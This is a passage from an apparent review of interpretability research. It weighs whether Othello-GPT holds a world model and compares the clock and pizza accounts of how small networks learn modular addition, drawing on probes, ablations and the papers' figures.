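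The random labels may also be an unfair test of one kind of board model. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, but a network that encodes each square separately would naturally give them similar ones, which would lower its second score. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than average, which could explain some of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625. But this would not explain why training failed to improve the first score. On balance, transfer in these experiments is biased towards the legal moves but not limited to them.

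### How much of the board is there

If Othello-GPT has only a partial model of the board, flipped discs are an obvious place to look for gaps. A much simpler procedure could record who placed each disc and ignore flips. It would still get many squares right, so a high probe score might partly reflect this shortcut.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used that simplified board as a baseline for the original Othello-GPT. With "mine", "yours" and empty as the labels, a linear probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The network's activations therefore encode nearly all the effects of flipping, so the partial-model objection has to be about how the network uses the board.

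Other networks appear to learn similar features. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which means matching a network's internal features to parts of the board using patterns in the features, without labelled examples of the matches. This addresses a common worry that ordinary probes, which are trained on labelled boards, may compute some of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. The board features were also very similar across models.

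The result makes it less likely that the board representation in Othello-GPT is an accident of one network's design. But "up to 99%" describes only the best scores, and all seven models learned from the same game, so they could share shortcuts as well as a board representation. Grounding, like probing, cannot show that a model uses these features to choose its moves.

Cao and colleagues argue that being able to decode the board from a network is little evidence that the network has captured the rules by which boards change. They inserted illegal moves into games and found that linear probes could distinguish them from legal moves and identify whether a move was illegal because the square was occupied, it trapped no pieces or it was played out of turn. This is limited evidence, because a network that predicts legal moves has to encode legality somewhere.

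Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It compares how much the activations change from move to move before and after a given point in the game. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They leave the question of cause and effect to later work.

### What a world model has to include

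*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term "world model" has no precise definition. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game like Othello by a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after each move. A researcher looking for a world model could ask for evidence that the network represents the board, or that it represents the rules as well.

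Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the board to count as having a model of the game. They deny that good performance is enough, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe moves perfectly from a table of memorised sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game.

Research on planning commonly uses a stricter definition of a world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes one as a predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. For Othello, this definition requires a general rule for getting from one board to the next. The experiments on Othello-GPT show that its activations encode the board after each move, but not that it has such a rule.

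Beckmann and Queloz treat tracking the state of the world as one level of understanding and finding a compact principle behind many facts as a higher one. They expect both to coexist with cruder heuristics in the same network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes more to Othello-GPT, treating it as having learned an internal model of the rules as well as the board.

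Coherence over all sequences is the most demanding requirement. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample refutes soundness. They trained 24 networks on chess and had an opponent choose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. None of the networks was sound. The opponent forced an illegal move from a network trained on ten million random games in 97.2% of attempts, compared with 67.3% for an opponent playing at random.

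Balogh and Jelasity also tried choosing moves that made a probe misread the board. If the decoded board guided the chess network's moves, this should have caused more illegal replies than random play did, but it caused fewer, succeeding in only 54.1% of attempts. They conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their networks. However, their probes read the last layer, where edits had no effect in an Othello network either, so the chess networks might still use a board in earlier layers.

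Experiments have settled that the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games has an internal board. If it relied only on surface statistics, editing that board should not have made it predict the moves that are legal on the edited board, but it did. Researchers only partly understand how the network computes the board. They have traced local rules, but they have neither found nor ruled out a compact procedure for computing the colours.

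Whether this counts as a world model depends on the definition. Li and colleagues require only a board that researchers can decode and that affects the network's moves. There is not yet enough evidence to say the network meets a definition that requires a compact update rule. It fails one that requires perfect coherence, because even this network occasionally ranks an illegal move first.

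## The case for two algorithms in modular addition: clock and pizza

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The task is simple enough that researchers can propose complete procedures as formulas and compare them with what a network computes, whereas nobody has written down the full procedure Othello-GPT uses to work out its board.

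A clock face also represents numbers as points on a circle. Each hour takes up 30°, so the number n sits at an angle of 30n degrees, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. For any modulus p, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2π/p. Adding p moves the point once round the circle, back to where it started, so the wrapping happens automatically.

Networks trained on modular addition often arrange their embeddings in circles, although the training data contains no reference to circles. The dispute is about what a network does with its two input points. It might use the clock algorithm, which multiplies the points' coordinates in a way that adds their angles, or the pizza algorithm, which averages the points and finds the answer from the midpoint.

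### How the clock works

A network that holds only coordinates can add two angles by using the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Modulo 12, the number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). Applying the identities to these coordinates gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, which is the position of 1.

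The network then gives each possible answer c a logit. It multiplies the coordinates of the new point by those of c and adds the results, which gives cos(w(a+b−c)). The logit is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise. For 10 + 3, the answer 1 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

With a large modulus, neighbouring answers get almost the same logit. Networks solve this by using several circles that place the numbers in different orders. On a circle of frequency k, each step covers k times the usual angle, so w becomes 2πk/p. Modulo 113, an answer off by 8 gets a logit of 0.998 on the circle with k = 14, almost as much as the correct answer, but −0.990 on the circle with k = 35. When the network adds the logits from several circles, only the correct answer has a high total.

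### Evidence for the clock

The clock account comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. They examined one network in detail and repeated the main tests on four others.

Some of the evidence comes from the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used just five of them. To turn the MLP's activations into logits, the clock needs a cosine direction and a sine direction for each frequency. Ten such directions accounted for the relevant weights with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their overall size.

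The activations also fit the proposed algorithm. Along each of the ten directions, a single term of the form cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation. Five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), one per frequency, together explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues then used ablations to test whether the network relies on these quantities. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, but removing everything except the five reduced the loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Keeping only the part of the MLP's activations that lay along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that part made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The four other networks used three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, and responded to the ablations in the same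 way.

These results are strong evidence that the network computes the cosine and sine of the summed angle and uses them to answer. There is less evidence about how it multiplies. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information from each position by a weight that depends on the inputs. Two of the four heads did this, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly amplified the embeddings. For the remaining three frequencies, the multiplication has to happen in the MLP. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, point out that the study described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it computes the outputs.

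### A change that the outputs did not reveal

The "grokking" in the paper's title is a delayed kind of learning. The network soon answered its training pairs perfectly but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to examine earlier stages of training. They measured the loss with only those frequencies kept in the logits and, separately, the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on new pairs barely changed. It then shed the memorised answers, and the loss on new pairs fell suddenly.

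They attribute the switch to weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights. The clock needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so the rule favours it once it works. Barez and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely for grokking. The measures only work in retrospect, because someone first has to identify the finished algorithm. But they illustrate why outputs are a poor guide to algorithms, since the outputs hardly changed for 8,000 passes while a new procedure formed inside the network.

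### How the pizza works

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, tested what happens when attention heads cannot multiply. They replaced the attention weights with constants, so each head always adds the information from the two positions in equal amounts. The MLP then receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings. These networks still learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

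Averaging two points on a circle gives a midpoint with these coordinates:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is a point at half the angle of a + b, so the answer can be computed from the midpoint's direction. The factor in front depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it sets the midpoint's distance from the centre.

This factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. For example, 0 + 1 and 6 + 7 both equal 1 modulo 12, but the first pair has its midpoint at 15° and the second at 195°. Doubling these angles gives 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. For any given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The region closest to that line is a pair of opposite slices, hence the name "pizza".

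The network can double an angle without multiplying because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. If it takes the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates and subtracts the second from the first, it gets approximately the cosine of the doubled angle, scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The MLP can easily compute absolute values because each neuron outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the outputs of two neurons with opposite inputs add up to an absolute value.

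For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07). The two calculations give the point (0.18, 0.09), which is at about 27°. The nearest number is 1, at 30°, so the approximation is good enough. Comparing the result with each possible answer, as in the clock algorithm, gives a logit of approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the clock's logit multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 12, the two algorithms give the correct answer these logits:

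| Inputs | Correct answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The clock works equally well for all three pairs. The pizza works well for 0 and 1, which are neighbours, and less well for 10 and 3. It fails for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so a network that has only the midpoint cannot distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10.

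When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but modulo 59 the extra factor still falls as low as 0.03. A pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so a pizza network needs several circles even more than a clock network does.

### Two networks that add modulo 59

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that both performed modular addition perfectly. They argued that Model A, which had constant attention, uses the pizza algorithm, while Model B, which had ordinary attention, uses the clock algorithm. They also developed measures based on two of the differences between the algorithms.

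| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity measures how closely a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings align. Each gradient points in the direction in which changing that embedding would raise the logit fastest. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and possible answers.

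The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect and the score should be 100%. The clock multiplies the coordinates of one embedding by those of the other, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Under the clock's formula, the angle between the gradients is w(a−b), and its cosine averages zero over all pairs, so a pure clock should score 0%. Model B's 33% is far below the pizza's score but also above the clock's.

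Model A's score rules out the clock's multiplication, but it does not show that the model doubles the angle of a midpoint. With constant attention, the MLP receives little except the sum of the embeddings, so any procedure it learned would have nearly symmetric gradients. Zhong and colleagues use the score to exclude the clock and rely on distance irrelevance to identify the pizza.

Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit within each difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a perfect pizza, pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, so the score is 0. A score near 1 means that knowing the difference barely helps to predict the logit.

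The score is undefined for a perfect clock, because every correct answer would have the same logit and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Model B's score of 0.85 therefore describes its departures from a perfect clock, which do not depend much on a − b. This is good evidence that Model B does not use the pizza algorithm, but weaker evidence that it uses the clock.

### Isolating one circle

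Zhong and colleagues also altered the embeddings, using principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) to keep one circle and delete everything else. If the accounts are right, a pizza network reduced to one circle should fail for pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite on it, while a clock network should not.

That is what happened. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle, Model A was right 32.8% of the time overall. With three circles it reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for what appears to be the same test of Model A.)

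The researchers then compared Model A's logits for every possible answer with both formulas. On each of Model A's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%. They reported this comparison only for this model.

The gap between the two figures matters more than either figure alone, because each formula partly fits the other algorithm's logits. The pizza's extra factor has an average of 2/π and its square has an average of 1/2, so the best-fitting clock formula explains (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or about 81%, of the variation in perfect pizza logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same figure from artificial logits, both for the clock formula fitted to pizza logits and for the pizza formula fitted to clock logits. The clock formula can therefore explain 75% of the variation without this being evidence of a clock. But if Model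 A had used the clock algorithm, the pizza formula should have explained only about 81% of the variation, not 99%.

Model A had three more circles, which Zhong and colleagues call "accompanying pizzas". Each places next to each other numbers that are nearly opposite on one of the main circles, so it works best where the main circle fails. They contributed little to the finished network, which was still 99.7% accurate without them. In another network with constant attention, removing such a circle early in training lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles help at first and that weight decay later shrinks them.

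### Between the pizza and the clock

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. The attention rate set the mixture, from 0 for constant attention, as in Model A, to 1 for ordinary attention, as in Model B.

Low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks. The wider the network, the higher the attention rate needed for clocks to become more common than pizzas. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the network's linear layers and its attention, since widening a network makes the linear layers more capable but leaves each attention weight a single number. They saw the same pattern with a different type of neuron, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input.

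Networks with ordinary attention can learn the clock, but they don't always. After several attempts with networks 1,024 numbers wide instead of 128, the researchers found one with ordinary attention that had a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a pizza by their definition. They also saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of another network with ordinary attention, but it faded as training went on.

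The boundary between clocks and pizzas depends partly on the cut-off researchers choose. Zhong and colleagues say clocks typically have a distance irrelevance above 0.4, but they used a cut-off of 0.6 to locate the transition. They call the transition sharp in their introduction and continuous later on. They also suggest that some networks in between are hybrids, with some circles acting as clocks and others as pizzas, but they did not examine a hybrid's internals to confirm this.

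Most of the networks were neither clocks nor pizzas. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that added perfectly had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The embeddings of the rest formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work. Their main plots of the transition at different attention rates and widths include only circular networks, and the plots are noisier when the other networks are included. The clock and the pizza are therefore the main candidates for only a minority of networks, and how the majority add is unknown.

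### How much of the evidence is internal

Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its logits, not by the circuit that produces them. They do so because any weighted sum of the two input points' coordinates that treats both inputs alike contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). Many different circuits could start from such a sum and produce the same pattern in the logits, and the researchers found some that were more complicated than the simple circuit with absolute values.

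The definition is convenient for sorting hundreds of networks automatically, but anyone can calculate its deciding measure, distance irrelevance, from a network's logits, which are its outputs, without looking inside. The usual problem with outputs is that two algorithms can give identical answers. The clock and the pizza also choose the same answers, but they assign them different scores, so here the outputs carry some information about the procedure.

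Distance irrelevance can still mislead. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and that had no attention heads to multiply with. These networks still tended to have very high distance irrelevance, as clocks do. After the researchers isolated the circles in one such network, its logits were similar to a clock's but not the same.

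Gradient symmetricity and circle isolation are internal evidence because measuring them requires access to gradients and embeddings. The paper's most direct internal evidence comes from a network other than Model A or Model B, with two hidden layers and no attention. Zhong and colleagues traced its calculation through the weights from start to finish. Almost every hidden unit was used for a single circle. For one circle, they wrote out the contributions of 44 units and showed that these contributions together closely approximate the cosine of the doubled angle. This shows that a trained network can run the pizza algorithm, but they did not trace Model A's weights in the same way.

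Yip and colleagues later filled much of this gap by explaining the MLPs of one-layer transformers with constant attention, again modulo 59. They found that each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and gives the largest boost to the logits of answers at twice that angle. Modulo 12, such a neuron might respond to midpoints near 15° and raise the logit of 1, which sits at 30°. When the neurons' directions are spread around the circle, their contributions add up to approximately the right cosine, much as narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, this approximation was within 3–5% of the exact value. A basic requirement of the account is that neurons use the same main frequency for input and output, and 100 of 151 networks met it. In those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles.

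This is better evidence for angle doubling than any pattern in the logits. But Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their main network's logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The pizza formula's poorer fit cannot mean that this network multiplied in its attention heads, because its attention was constant.

They traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency. This signal adds to the correct logit when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite on the circle, which makes up for the pizza algorithm's weakness there. Each neuron's output is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. For the part of the logits that comes from the absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 85%. The other part made the complete logits look like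 a clock's. Model A may have shown a clearer pizza pattern because Zhong and colleagues used weight decay 200 times as strong, which could have removed most of this correction.

In models with constant attention, the internal evidence supports the pizza algorithm even where the logits resemble a clock. The evidence that Model B runs the clock is less direct. Its gradients and logits rule out a pure pizza, but Zhong and colleagues did not locate the multiplication inside it, and relied on its similarity to the network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza are versions of one algorithm. Nguyen (2026) still treats them as separate solutions in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, and extends the clock to modular multiplication.

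## The case that clock and pizza are one algorithm

Many interpretability researchers hope that networks trained on similar data develop similar internal procedures, because an explanation of one network would then carry over to others. This universality hypothesis looks doubtful if two small transformers can learn to add modulo 59 in unrelated ways. Two overlapping teams have argued, in different senses, that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits may differ in detail but argue that both carry out the same, more abstract procedure. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the circuits themselves are the same, and that trained networks do not learn the clock in the form Zhong and colleagues described.

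### Narrowing the answer down with cosets

The abstract procedure is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which describes when a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees a single answer because 7 and 13 have no common factor and the range contains 7 × 13 = 91 numbers. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

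A cosine wave can distinguish a coset from the other numbers. Modulo 6, for example, a cosine of frequency 2 (completing two cycles between 0 and 6) equals 1 at 0 and 3 and −0.5 at all other numbers. It separates the coset {0, 3} perfectly because 2 divides 6.

The main clock and pizza studies used the prime moduli 113 and 59, so the theorem can't split addition in them into smaller problems. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. On the circle of frequency 2 modulo 7, adding or subtracting 4 moves a number to an adjacent place, so the neighbours of 2 are 5 and 6, and the set {5, 2, 6} is an approximate coset.

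The table shows how two frequencies would score the possible answers to 5 + 4, which is 2 modulo 7.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 gives higher scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives higher scores to 5, 2 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets, so it gets the highest total.

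McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and say that networks carry it out with "simple neurons". The input to each such neuron is the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one depending on a and the other on b. Its effect on the logits is a wave of that frequency that peaks at the sum of the two input peaks. A neuron that responds most strongly to a = 5 and b = 4 therefore boosts the answer 2 most.

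They tested this description on networks with up to four layers. In plain MLPs, replacing the neurons with fitted waves kept accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, a model of simple neurons fitted the first layer well, but later layers also needed terms that depend on a + b. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, every type of network favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if cosets matter. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that match no exact coset, so they were not simply applying the original theorem.

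The broad definition of an approximate coset makes the theory hard to refute. Any wave is positive along some stretch of its circle, so a neuron that computes a wave automatically picks out an approximate coset. The experiments are strong evidence that neurons compute waves of a single frequency. The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is a way to describe how those waves combine, but the fits don't test it separately.

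The same study also suggests why Zhong and colleagues found non-circular embeddings in many networks. A plot of two principal components shows a circle if both come from the same frequency but a more complicated curve if they come from different ones, even though each frequency has its own circle. If this holds generally, many of those networks were using circles.

### Why a few frequencies are enough

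McCracken and colleagues treat the logits as a sum of cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. In this model, the chance that some wrong answer's logit stays close to the right one's grows in proportion to the modulus n. It shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of frequencies m, because each added frequency is another chance to separate the two logits. To keep this chance small, m therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

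More precisely, the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.16, this becomes m > ln n, which gives five frequencies for a modulus of 59 or 113. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to five. Making the modulus 1,000 times larger would add only about seven more frequencies.

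The derivation is a heuristic. It uses an approximation that is poor for some wrong answers, and McCracken and colleagues say it is unclear which values of ρ and δ best describe real networks. It also gives every frequency the same weight for every pair of inputs, as the clock does, and leaves out the factor that weakens a pizza's logits when the inputs are far apart. Even so, when the researchers trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus in all three.

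MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception. They learn about n/2 frequencies, which is every frequency available. Adding another layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Discs, doughnuts and circles

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the circuits more directly, using the values that reach the neurons of the first MLP layer before those neurons set negative values to zero. They took all the neurons of one frequency together, so that each pair of inputs becomes one point in a space with a dimension for each neuron. The points for all pairs form a shape, and the accounts predict different shapes:

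- The pizza algorithm averages two points on a circle, so its midpoints fill a disc.
- In the clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, attention has already added the angles. Only a + b matters, so the points lie on a circle.
- A network could also keep the positions of a and b separate, which would give a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

A simple neuron's value is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ set where the two waves peak. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the group carries only two independent numbers, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the shape is a disc. If the phases are independent, the group carries four numbers and the shape is a torus. The shape can't be the clock's circle in either case, because cos(w(a+b)) contains products such as cos wa cos wb, and adding a function of a to a function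 of b never produces such a product.

This theorem excludes the clock's circle only because it assumes that neurons receive sums of separate waves. The most direct evidence on whether trained networks lack the circle comes from Model A (pizza) and Model B (clock), which Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each model, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the points formed a disc and that two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. An MLP that received its two embeddings side by side needed four components, each explaining about 25%, as a torus would. The neurons in Models A and B were also most active when a and b were close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza.

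This is good evidence that attention in Model B does not finish adding the angles before the MLP. It is weaker evidence against the clock that Nanda and colleagues described, in which the MLP had to do the multiplication for three of the five frequencies. That kind of clock could also start from a disc, though it would then be much harder to distinguish from a pizza.

The remaining variance may also matter more than its size suggests. With only one circle, Model B could still add nearly opposite inputs, even though their midpoints are close to the centre of the disc. It probably does this using a weaker signal outside the two main components.

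### Comparing hundreds of networks

To find out whether the two released models were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks on addition modulo 59 and recorded which pair of inputs (a, b) activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. They then compared the distributions of these peaks between types of network using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. They repeated the comparison with each neuron's centre of activation instead of its peak.

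| Types of network compared | Peak activation | Centre of activation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and MLP with summed embeddings | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP with summed embeddings | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and MLP with side-by-side embeddings | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP with side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 0.195 |

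These figures come from the paper's appendix, which describes 703 networks of each type. The main text describes 703 networks in total and gives 0.024 and 0.018 for the two kinds of transformer. In both versions, the two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to the network with side-by-side embeddings.

The researchers also compared shapes using Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed spaces. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 networks of each type at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the MLP with summed embeddings mostly had discs, while the MLP with side-by-side embeddings had a torus. In later layers, the first three types had discs or circles. The method can mistake a ring with a small hole for a disc, and when the researchers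 checked some of the discs in the logits by hand, all of them were rings. This error is unlikely to have hidden a clock in the first layer, because a clock's circle would have a large hole.

All these comparisons sort networks by type of attention rather than by algorithm, which is a weakness. Zhong and colleagues had already found a network with ordinary attention that met their definition of a pizza. If many networks with ordinary attention are pizzas, the two groups will look alike even if some networks with ordinary attention are clocks.

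### The differences that remain

Every difference in the paper's tables is statistically significant, including those between the two kinds of transformer. Significance alone is weak evidence against the claim, and the size of the differences matters more, because the researchers drew 20,000 points from each distribution for their main comparison, and a sample that large can make a trivial difference significant.

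Gradient symmetricity, which measures how similarly the two inputs affect the logits, is harder to reconcile with a single circuit. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated it for every combination of inputs and answer and found a discrepancy of 0.775 between the two kinds of transformer, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table. The discrepancy in distance irrelevance was 0.208. Yet they conclude that the two kinds are "very close to each other under all metrics".

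They point out that the groups overlap, so neither measure always identifies the type of attention. They also argue that the measures only detect whether neurons have equal phases for the two inputs. Even if they are right, the two groups still differ in their phases, and the average difference between the groups remains strong although some individual networks overlap.

The appendix also concludes from these measures that both kinds of transformer are "far from vector addition". This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which identifies the disc in their first layers as the result of adding two vectors.

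Some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also have a second-order term, which depends on a + b directly. This term can come from multiplying waves but not from adding separate ones. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, too weak to produce the term in every neuron. Their statement that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice" is too strong, because some of their networks do part of the multiplication that defines the clock, even though they rarely or never have a pure clock's circle in the first layer.

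### How the neurons' contributions add up

A disc at the input to the MLP does not explain how the network gets from a midpoint to an answer. For networks with constant attention, Yip and colleagues wrote the angle doubling as an integral that the MLP's neurons approximate:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π, k is the frequency (including the factor 2π/p) and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first cosine is a neuron's response to the midpoint, and the second is its effect on the logit of answer c. These waves match McCracken and colleagues' simple neurons when the two input phases are equal.

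Yip and colleagues used the integral to prove upper bounds on the MLP's error from its weights, without running it on every input. For the four main frequencies, the bounds on relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. These are far above the actual errors, but they show that the integral describes some of what the weights do.

The weaker signal at twice the main frequency compensates for the pizza's weakness, which makes the boundary between the two algorithms less clear. This signal was the second-strongest wave in about 84% of neurons across 151 networks. A network can therefore move its logits closer to a clock's by strengthening this signal, without using attention to multiply.

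He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe the process as majority voting. They studied networks with one hidden layer and no attention, which added the two inputs and learned sums modulo 23. Each neuron gives some support to the right answer but also supports wrong ones, depending on its phase. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread, most of the support for wrong answers cancels out.

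They made this exact for an idealised network that squares each neuron's input and has equal numbers of neurons at every frequency. Up to a constant factor, the logit of answer c is

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the right answer, 11, scores 10.5. The answers 6 and 16, which are twice 3 and twice 8, score 4.75 each, and all the others score −1. These false peaks come from the pizza's distance factor, which is squared in this network. Multiplying that factor by the wave centred on a + b creates weaker copies centred on 2a and 2b. The right answer still wins, and its lead grows as training makes the weights larger.

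He and colleagues also changed the activation function of a trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with functions such as x³ that keep the sign of their input. This agrees with Yip and colleagues' finding that the absolute-value part of ReLU carries out the pizza algorithm. Neither study tests whether networks with ordinary attention work in the same way.

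### A similar dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Researchers trained networks to predict the result of one shuffle followed by another, and again disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the clock that also covers networks trained to combine shuffles. A matrix can represent each shuffle, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the result with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. In one network trained on S₅, the group of all shuffles of five items,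 two representations explained 99.9% of the variation in the embedding weights but only 59% of the variation in the logits. In networks that added modulo 113, the figure for the logits was 95–98%.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a shuffle is even or odd. They argued that each neuron tests whether a shuffle belongs to a coset, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 5.

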